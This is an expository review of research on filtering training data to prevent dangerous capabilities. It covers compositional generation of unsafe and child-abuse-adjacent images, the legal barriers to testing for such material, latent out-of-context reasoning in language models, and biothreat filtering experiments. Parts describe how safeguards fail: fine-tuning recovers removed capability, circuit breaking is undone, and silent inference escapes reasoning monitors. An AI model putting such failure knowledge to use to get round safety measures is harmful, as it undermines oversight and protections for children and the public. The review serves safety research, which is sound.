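Friedrich and colleagues conclude by elimination that the residual unsafe rate comes at least partly from the image generator's ability to compose unsafe content from individually safe pictures. They did not trace any unsafe output to the safe pictures that made it possible, or show that withholding one of the supposed parts would prevent it. The concept-graph experiment, by contrast, gave direct evidence of composition.

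Composition is a plausible explanation, because many experiments have shown image generators producing combinations that were absent from their training data. But the tests did not exclude other explanations. For instance, the safe data may contain many borderline pictures, each just mild enough to pass the filter. A model could then produce unsafe outputs by exaggerating a single concept in those pictures, without combining two.

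The kinds of unsafe output also make it uncertain whether the model produced them by combining harmless concepts. In a sample of 609 unsafe pictures from the filtered model, the prompts most often concerned nudity (154) and violence (129), and only 34 concerned hate. Hateful combinations of harmless parts are the standard example of compositional harm, while a violent picture may be harmful because of a single element. A model could still build that element from harmless shapes and textures, but this would be composition at a much finer level than combining a portrait with a caption.

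If composition causes the residual unsafe rate and larger models compose better, we might expect that rate to rise with model size. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model three times as large on the filtered data and found almost no change, at 16.3%. One comparison over a threefold range can't settle whether composition is the cause, especially since the smaller model may already have been able to compose most of what the prompts requested.

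Most of the prompts that produced unsafe pictures did so only some of the time. Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. All the pictures were safe for 57% of the prompts, some but not all were unsafe for 40%, and all were unsafe for only 2%. A capability evaluation that generates one picture per prompt would therefore miss many prompts that sometimes produce unsafe pictures.

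### How long the benefit lasts

Developers usually train a model further before release, so a filter's benefit has to last through that training. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a small collection of attractive pictures that the four classifiers had labeled safe. Every model then produced unsafe outputs more often. The filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the models trained on about 8 million pictures.

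The filtered model was still the safest after fine-tuning, but the gap between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the models draw more realistically, which would make unsafe content more likely to count as unsafe, but they did not test this. The finding means that a safety measurement taken after pretraining can be out of date by release, even if developers add no unsafe material.

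### Child protection

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest policy case of compositional harm, because a training set may lawfully contain each of its parts but the combination is illegal. AI-generated material also harms real children. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it revictimises survivors, is used for extortion, and makes it harder for police to find children who are being abused. The paper reports that the main US reporting hotline received more than 440,000 reports related to such material in the first half of 2025.

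Developers can remove known abuse material by comparing training pictures with databases of digital fingerprints, and classifiers can find some of the rest. Removing this material is essential, but a model may still learn about children and adult sexual content from separate pictures and combine the two. The nonprofits Thorn, which develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, therefore advise developers to keep depictions of children and adult sexual content apart in training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

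This advice requires excluding one of the two concepts entirely. Creţu and colleagues describe the recommendation as removing children from collections that include adult sexual content, while Kale and colleagues describe it as removing the adult material. A model trained without depictions of children also loses the ability to produce harmless images, such as ordinary family and school scenes. Excluding adult material requires developers to decide what counts as sexual content and how to treat medical pictures.

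### Why developers may not test the harm directly

A developer would normally check such a filter by asking the trained model for the forbidden output. Kale and colleagues explain that in the United States this test would be a crime, because it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material intentionally, even to find out whether a safeguard works. With a few narrow exceptions, developers also may not possess or train on such material, so no standard collection exists for testing.

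Organisations with more legal authority cannot easily test the models either. Reporting hotlines are allowed to hold the material and can give other institutions limited, secure access to it for building detection tools, but they are not allowed to generate it to assess a model. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to generate it, but often lack the money or technical expertise. Even where testing is lawful, it can traumatise the people who have to look at the results.

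Kale and colleagues call these restrictions ethical and necessary. They argue that AI safety research has mostly assumed that testers can see the harmful data and produce the harmful output, and that methods built on this assumption fail when they are needed for child protection. In response to the objection that existing methods would be enough if developers applied them more consistently, they accept that filtering, testing and monitoring are common to many kinds of harm, but say that the legal limits sometimes require new techniques.

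Developers report either testing harmless proxies or avoiding such tests altogether, but the public can seldom tell which a given developer does. Kale and colleagues looked for public safety documents on 14 widely used image and video generators and found them for nine. Only two of the nine, both from OpenAI, reported an evaluation aimed at child sexual abuse material. Other developers may still have safeguards that they do not describe, since publishing details can help offenders as well as the public.

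### What studies with harmless proxies conclude

Researchers have used ordinary attributes to study whether keeping concepts apart in training data prevents a model from combining them. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of people with a particular hair colour and pictures of people with eyeglasses, but none of people with both. The models could still generate people with both. Creţu and colleagues also used eyeglasses as a proxy to study what happens when developers try to remove depictions of children from training data.

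Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind offer limited protection if the developer keeps control of the model, and none if the developer publishes its weights, because others can then change the model. Automatic detection is imperfect, so some unwanted pictures stay in the data. The filters also made the models worse at drawing harmless subjects related to children, such as playgrounds, and changed how they depicted some adults. Removing a common and mostly harmless concept clearly makes a model worse in some ways, whereas the filter in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment had no measurable effect on quality.

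Kale and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about partial filtering. Like the concept-graph experiment, their study suggests that a model needs enough examples of a concept before it can readily combine it with others, so making a concept rarer might help. They still consider the standard very demanding and call for formal guarantees, which no current method provides. They also list selective prevention, in which a model keeps two concepts but cannot combine them, as an open problem. Solving it would spare developers from having to remove one of the concepts.

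These proxy experiments show that keeping concepts separate in the training data does not reliably prevent a model from combining them. They can't show how often this separation would fail for the illegal combination. Eyeglasses are a small accessory that changes little else in a picture, and Jeong and colleagues found that models recombine some attributes more easily than others. Other safeguards in a finished product, such as filters on prompts and outputs, may also treat the real case differently from its proxy. Creţu and colleagues describe how hard it is to get robust evidence about abuse material from such evaluations.

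Developers should not present data filtering as proof that a model lacks the capability. Filtering may still make misuse harder, and removing abuse material is justified in any case, because keeping it would be illegal and harm the children it shows.

### Proposals for lawful testing

Kale and colleagues propose that lawmakers allow vetted institutions to evaluate models for this capability under secure, narrowly defined conditions. They also want governments to fund standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to set up public benchmarking of safety tools. Under their proposal, developers would have to disclose whether they had filtered their training data for abuse material, and assess risks to children before releasing a model.

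In the meantime, they recommend that developers work with hotlines and law enforcement, which have lawful access that developers lack. They also encourage research on ways to audit a model without generating pictures. Such methods could reduce the legal problem and the harm to testers, but researchers have not yet shown that examining a model's internals can reliably reveal this capability.

Kale and colleagues warn that authorised testing could lead to leaks, misuse or distress unless strict rules govern who takes part and what happens to the results. These rules are difficult to write because very specific requirements soon become outdated as models change, while broad ones tend to be enforced unevenly. Kale and colleagues also argue that delay leads to more victims.

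### The state of the law

The United Kingdom has begun to create a legal route for testing whether models can produce abuse material. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they ran such tests. The government had already proposed a power to authorise them. Its amendments extended that power to cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and some written material, such as advice on grooming.

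These provisions became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to specified offences. The defence can cover testing whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary technology could be used to create it. The second kind of test would apply to an image generator sold for general use.

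Under the Act, a tester needs regulations to be made under section 111 and an authorisation from the Secretary of State. Without these, the legal risk that Hanson described remains. The regulations may set conditions and fees, allow an authorisation to be suspended or withdrawn, and create offences for breaches. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, reports in *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) that Hanson promised Parliament would have to approve the regulations and testers would face strict safeguards and oversight.

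Ministers could choose testers outside the industry. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025), a news summary of the government's announcement, gives the example of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse material from the internet. Sections 111 and 112 permit testing but do not require developers to test a model or submit it to someone else, although the summary refers to new obligations for developers.

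The same Act creates a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, which had not yet taken effect when the testing power did. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. The offence therefore does not make a general-purpose model illegal merely because it might combine two lawful concepts. The factsheet also says the testing defence could allow suitable organisations to possess such tools to study them.

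Kale and colleagues say the United States has no comparable route, so they ask lawmakers to create one. American developers who want to assess this capability must still rely on proxies or on whatever law enforcement agencies can do.

Authorised testers could find out whether results from harmless proxies hold for the real case, which no published experiment can currently establish. But they could not certify that a model is incapable of producing the material because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, nobody can try every possible input.

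## Language models that infer what no document states

Developers who filter text face a similar uncertainty, because deleting every document that states a dangerous fact may leave others that together imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can piece together a fact that its training documents only imply. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "inductive" because the model has to combine evidence from many documents, none of which is enough by itself.

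Each of their experiments has a hidden fact z. One procedure, φ_T, uses z to generate training documents that never state it, and another, φ_E, uses z to generate test questions of a different kind. The researchers fine-tune a model on documents from φ_T(z) and then ask it questions from φ_E(z). The model has to answer without the documents in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The hidden fact is a harmless proxy for a dangerous one that a developer has deleted.

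### Naming a city from its distances

In the main example, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data replaced each name with a code such as "City 50337". Each item gave only the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place, for instance that City 50337 is about 16,900 km from Sydney.

In principle, a few exact distances are enough to locate a city. The distance from Sydney puts it on a circle around Sydney, the distance from a second city leaves at most two points, and the distance from a third usually shows which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away, adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, and rounding the result to the nearest hundred. Paris and London are only about 340 km apart, so a single one of these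 distances could not reliably distinguish them.

The training data compared each coded city with 500 known cities, giving both distance and direction in five wordings, for 5,000 items per coded city. Another 45 items per coded city compared it with itself and the other coded cities. The five coded cities together had 25,225 items, and the model trained on each item once.

The researchers did this with ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022, each with different codes. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models also had to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries. They gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. To answer, a model had to work out where the city was and combine that with what it had already learned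 about food.

A model might say "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To get a baseline, the researchers measured how often the models named each city when asked about a randomly chosen code. The models named the city much more often when asked about its own code, so fame alone doesn't explain the result.

However, a city's fame did influence the models' answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers chose famous cities. This limits what the experiment shows about filtering. The models already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect a code to it, whereas a model trained on thoroughly filtered text might have no concept of the dangerous fact.

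### Coins, functions and hidden values

The other four tasks depended less on familiar names. In one, each training item reported a single toss of a coin, and the model had to learn how biased the coin was. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the model had to combine evidence from many items. All the models favoured 80% when asked directly, but those trained on an 80% coin favoured it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4, its more capable successor.

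In another task, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions under meaningless names. It could write definitions for most of them and could often work backwards from an output to its input. It could define functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, so it was not merely recalling common examples. It did poorly on functions that both multiplied and added. When it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

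A harder version mixed two unnamed functions. GPT-3.5 did poorly at identifying the pair but still beat the baseline. In the last task, the model saw only whether sums of several variables were odd or even, and had to find each variable's hidden value, 0 or 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, and the open model Llama 3 produced similar results.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. In three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from better inference. But OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that larger models are better at such inference.

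The researchers also put up to 200 relevant training items into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. GPT-3.5 then did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and odd-or-even sums. It learned something about the functions, but less than from fine-tuning. A developer who tested documents by pasting a sample into a prompt could therefore miss an inference that the model would make after training on all of them. The comparison put prompting at some disadvantage, because fine-tuning used thousands more items and the model could not reason in writing about the items in the prompt.

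Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. The training sets in their experiments also made inference unusually easy, because every item gave evidence about one of a few hidden facts. Ordinary training data scatter such evidence among unrelated documents, though their greater variety might also help a model generalize.

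Later work applied the idea to models' own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models could say what behaviour their fine-tuning had taught them. The paper classes this ability as the same kind of reasoning.

### Two facts from separate documents

Models do much worse when a conclusion depends on joining two newly learned facts. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, tested this with the birth years of invented people. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B-Chat until it knew the individual facts, then asked about conclusions that followed from them:

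| Conclusion to infer | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people were born in the same year, from both years | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| A person's birth year, from that of someone born in the same year | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Whether two people were born in the same year, from a third person born that year | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

The model could do the reasoning, because it succeeded when the facts were in the prompt. Harder versions, which required comparing or calculating years, gave much the same results. Placing the related facts next to each other in training hardly helped, and neither did training on thousands of examples of the conclusions. The model did slightly better when it learned a birth year in English and had to give it in another language, averaging 9.6% across nine languages, compared with 5% for guessing. Four other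 models also did poorly. None of the five had more than 13 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans included GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a town called Showing." For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included questions that joined the facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine them. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts.

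All four models in the experiment recalled the separate facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer questions about the 243 chains immediately. Because GPT-4o failed, it is unlikely that Hu and colleagues got their results only because they used small models.

The models may have stored the second fact in layers too low to use it, as in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' small model. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and higher layers on the second. The model still failed. They also point out that if models stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50% instead of at chance.

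The researchers suspect that the problem is how the model represents the linking name. "Hay" is the answer to produce when the model learns whom Russ married, but the starting point for a lookup when it learns where Hay was born. A representation that suits one role may not suit the other. This is still a hypothesis, and training the model to represent the linking name internally did not help either.

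The models could join facts in other conditions. Accuracy rose above chance when both facts always appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, and when one was a real fact the model had learned in pretraining. In one test of the last condition, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created a given person's favourite language. Across many questions that combined a fictional fact with a real one, the model answered about 20% correctly. It knew the real fact about 65% of the time, so if all its correct answers came from those cases, it made the connection in about 31% of them.

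### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that representing City 50337 as Paris makes every distance in the city task easier to predict, so training rewards the model for finding the hidden fact. A model learning about Russ's marriage gets no comparable reward, since knowing where Hay was born does not help it predict whom Russ married.

The experiments also differ in how familiar their subjects were to the model. The coded cities stood for famous ones, and the programming languages were real, but Russ, Hay and Showing existed only in the fine-tuning data. The functions show that inference does not require a famous name, although the model had already learned about addition and division.

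The direction in which a model learns a fact can also matter. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Hu and colleagues think this explains some of the failures they saw, because their tests often required the model to start from one person and find another born in the same year. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same document, they avoided the problem by placing them in logical order. This may be why shared documents helped in their experiment but not in Hu and colleagues'.

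These differences suggest that the text left after filtering is riskier when thousands of documents bear on the same deleted fact, or when a new fact connects with something the model already knows well. A conclusion that depends on two obscure sentences in separate documents seems safer, at least if the model has to answer immediately. None of the experiments tested dangerous knowledge, so this is an inference from proxies.

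By 2025, several experiments had shown that models sometimes make such inferences, but the main uncertainty was how often. Balesni and colleagues cite work that found both two-step reasoning and shortcuts that skip the intermediate step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In their own comparison of leading models on questions about real people and places, larger models seemed to need written reasoning less. But those models may have memorised some of the answers from documents that contained both facts. Failures in one generation of models may not persist in the next, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues overcame one by changing their model's design.

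### When the model can write out its reasoning

The models that failed to say where Russ's spouse was born did well once they could write the answer in steps. A model first wrote that Russ is married to Hay and then recalled where Hay was born, so it answered two easy questions instead of one difficult one. Leading models now routinely reason in writing before they answer, so experiments that forbid it underestimate what a user could get from these models. Such experiments measure what a model can infer without leaving a visible record, which matters more to people who want to monitor its reasoning.

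Writing out reasoning steps helps only if the model can recall each fact. Hu and colleagues taught LLaMA2 to state the relevant facts before answering. When the model only had to recall the birth years of two people named in the question, its accuracy rose from about 50% to 93.5%. When it had to recall who else was born in the same year as a given person, it never found the right name, and its final answers stayed close to chance.

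The wording of these questions also indicated which facts to combine. For example, asking where Russ's spouse was born specifies both steps. A user looking for an unknown danger couldn't specify the steps, so the model would have to identify which of the many facts it knows belong together. Success on two-step questions therefore shows that a model can reach a conclusion when asked for it, but doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

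When a model writes out its reasoning, developers have a chance to notice a dangerous inference as the model makes it. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing this directly by having a second model monitor what the first writes during realistic tasks. They consider two-step trivia questions a poor substitute, because in a real task the relevant facts may already be in the model's context.

### Mathematical results that no document contained

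Models that reason at length in writing have since made much larger discoveries. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 and which many other results depended on. The solution to such a famous open problem is much less likely to have been in the training data than the combinations in *Skill-Mix*, where Yu and colleagues could only estimate how many were missing.

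The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 1,000 for ten switches. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. More precisely, the claim is that for some constant δ greater than 0, no algorithm can always finish in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. However small δ is, the new algorithm takes fewer steps than this once n is large enough.

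Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked expresses the intended result. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement and found that it does, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

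There is good evidence that the proof was new. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves joined the team that worked to understand it, according to the China Science Daily newspaper article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team rewrote it before publication. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core of such an algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The fact that two companies' models reached the same conclusion suggests that the necessary knowledge was already available, although nobody had put it together.

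Other claims of novelty have been weaker. Live in the Future (2026), a commentary site, recounts that an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had found solutions already in print. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Such questions are harder to settle, because a search of the literature can't show whether a model has seen unpublished work.

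A new result also doesn't necessarily come from combining known parts in a new way. The clearest evidence of such a combination is a different proof, announced in May 2026, which refuted a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were known but their use on this problem appeared to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

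Another report in Scientific American describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and extended them slightly. In the report, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that people may spend less time on problems with a reputation for being hard, and so overlook easy solutions. If experts overlook harmful combinations for the same reason, a combination's absence from the literature is poor evidence that a model could not find it.

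A new result does not always give anyone a practical ability. The refutation was a major theoretical discovery, but Szeider calculated that the algorithm OpenAI published does no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Models have been much less inventive in work that is harder to check. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

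Epoch AI has also tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to devise a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That method has a model teach itself using its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results for a single discovery, and the models may have been looking in reasonable but different directions, but the results show that a model with the relevant background knowledge will not necessarily find a useful new combination.

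Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program like Lean can check a proof quickly and without human help. A model can make thousands of attempts, and its developer can discard those that fail. The developer can also use the results of these checks as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade and so exaggerate what models can do in practice.

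Ideas in laboratory science can rarely be tested so quickly. An experiment may take weeks, and even a model that reasoned perfectly from everything ever written could be wrong about the result, because existing documents may not determine how materials behave. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to put into words. Success in mathematics therefore probably overstates how easily models could discover dangerous scientific knowledge that requires new experiments. Mathematics is a better guide where the measurements have already been published and only the conclusion is missing, as in the city task.

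### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also test whether a model can get from earlier knowledge to later knowledge by using one that has read nothing written after a certain year, asking it about discoveries made since then, and comparing its answers with what people found. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding version of this test, according to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal. He suggests training a model only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

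Researchers have built several models of this kind. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on a collection of about 54 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library. Ordinary fine-tuning would have introduced modern language and ideas, so the researchers limited the answers in their fine-tuning examples to words from the old source passages and a short list of common words such as "the".

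They did not ask the model to make any later discovery. They tested whether it understood language and whether it had stayed within its period, using descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. For each description, they calculated the model's surprise as

−log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes,

where P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description and its date. Surprise began to rise around 1913 and stayed higher for later events. For an ordinary modern model, it remained roughly level.

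Luo and colleagues also asked the model to explain events and give their dates. After one form of fine-tuning, it answered fully correctly for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. When dates were not counted, it scored 20.3% and 0.6%. The model may have absorbed more information from after its cutoff than it could reproduce, since it also failed to recall most events from before the cutoff.

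The researchers traced two of the leaks to the library's records, which sometimes date a journal by the year it began. Volumes printed decades later had passed the filter, so the model knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930, could name who was US president in 1936. Excluding everything written after a certain date is simpler than excluding everything dangerous, and careful researchers still could not do it perfectly.

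Dates are even harder to establish for older Chinese books. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first tried to collect texts written before 1840 by dating each book to the first dynasty named near its start. This rule assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. A more careful method left 12,262 books, but a check for signs of later text that the method had not used still found at least four books from after 1840. One medical classic also contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

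Compared with a modern model, the model Liu trained on this collection was worse at predicting descriptions of events after 1840 than descriptions of earlier ones. But its predictions began to worsen around 1820, when the collection's main court records end, so the change reflected the model's sources rather than a precise cutoff. None of Liu's tests revealed the later text that Liu knew was in the training data. A developer who tests only the finished model could similarly overlook material that a filter had missed.

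Leaks would be especially troublesome in Hassabis's test. If a model states that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, researchers can safely assume a leak, since nobody could have deduced this from books printed before 1914. But a correct account of general relativity could come either from reasoning or from a page of modern physics left in the training data by mistake, and researchers might not be able to tell which from the answer.

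Today's historical models are also too weak for their failures to be strong evidence. TypewriterLM correctly answered 27.9% of a hard set of school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Its collection has no sources in other languages, so it lacks the German papers in which Einstein worked out much of the theory. A more capable model would probably need more text than Luo and colleagues collected, and they expect leaks to become harder to prevent as collections grow.

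## Language models trained with dangerous text removed

Developers who delete dangerous text before training want to keep the model from learning the facts in it. This can fail if the filter misses some documents that state a fact, because the model can then recall it. It can also fail if the model re-derives the fact from the remaining documents, either silently (out-of-context reasoning) or step by step in writing. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models from scratch on filtered text. Their experiments give good evidence about recall but much less about re-derivation.

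### Removing text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a set of language models that differed in how much text about biological threats the researchers had removed beforehand. Most of the team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained a larger share of instructional and specialised text.

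The strong filter used a list of specialist terms and dropped any document that contained at least two of them. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the training data and 9.36% in the last part. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the last part to a trained classifier, which judged almost half of them safe to keep. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

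A word list also catches many harmless documents, so the models might have lost useful knowledge. EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, says the team was surprised that removing about a tenth of the data lowered most benchmark scores only slightly. They came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a public benchmark. Experts wrote these questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so the questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They do not test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

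### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, which requires no knowledge of biology. They had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so it scored only slightly higher than this rule. If a filtered model learned to pick the longest option, its score would make it seem to have dangerous knowledge that it lacked.

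They therefore prepared two stricter tests. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other was a completion-style test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the options side by side. The researchers calculated how surprising the model found each answer as a continuation of the question,

−log P(answer | question) / length of the answer,

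and counted the least surprising answer as its choice. Dividing by length keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more words.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the completion-style test. Filtering also lowered the multiple-choice score, but slightly less than circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtering did not noticeably reduce common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

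Another experiment also gave reason to distrust the scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False statements can't have taught the models the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

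### What the near-chance scores say about re-derivation

The completion-style test mainly measures recall, but it also provides some evidence about silent inference. GPT-3.5 could identify a coded city from thousands of distances. If the filtered models had inferred the deleted facts in the same way, they would have assigned higher probability to the correct answers than to the wrong ones. Their near-chance scores suggest that silent inference helped little on these questions at this model size.

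The models had no chance to reason in writing during the test, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to follow instructions. Some questions also require knowledge of specific experimental findings, which nobody could deduce from general biology. The results therefore don't show whether a model that reasons well could re-derive a conclusion that does follow from the remaining text.

The models were also weaker than other public models of similar size, because the researchers used most of their compute to compare filters. Near-chance scores from such models are good evidence that filtering can prevent recall, but poor evidence about models that can prove new theorems, which have far more knowledge to combine and are much better at combining it.

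Filtering may also work better for facts than for other kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. If this is right, filtering would protect better against a dangerous technical fact than against a demeaning caption.

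It might also help explain why these models fell to near chance while Friedrich and colleagues' image models still produced unsafe images at a substantial rate. Ordinary pictures may supply most of what a model needs to draw an unsafe one. But the two experiments measured such different things that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Further training and text in the prompt

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a safeguard has to keep working after whatever further training they do. O'Brien and colleagues first continued training their models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

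The filtered models remained substantially resistant to further training on text related to the deleted subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. This is the main evidence that filtering prevents a model from acquiring knowledge, rather than hiding knowledge the model already has.

O'Brien and colleagues add that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the cost of good training text to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. They also warn that methods they did not try might recover more, so their results are a lower bound on what someone could recover.

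The filter offered no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to use unfamiliar information in a prompt, which a model needs for most work.

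Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, so the two safeguards complement each other. However, no combination withstood every test. Because the summaries contained the answers, this experiment tested whether the models could use facts they were given, not whether they could deduce missing ones. It is still relevant to models that search the web, which can find a deleted fact without deducing it.

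### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much ability in a dangerous subject, so they used medicine as a harmless proxy and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

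Language models can learn from short passages scattered through other text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English pages with occasional French phrases. A filter that judged whole pages would have classified those pages as English and kept them.

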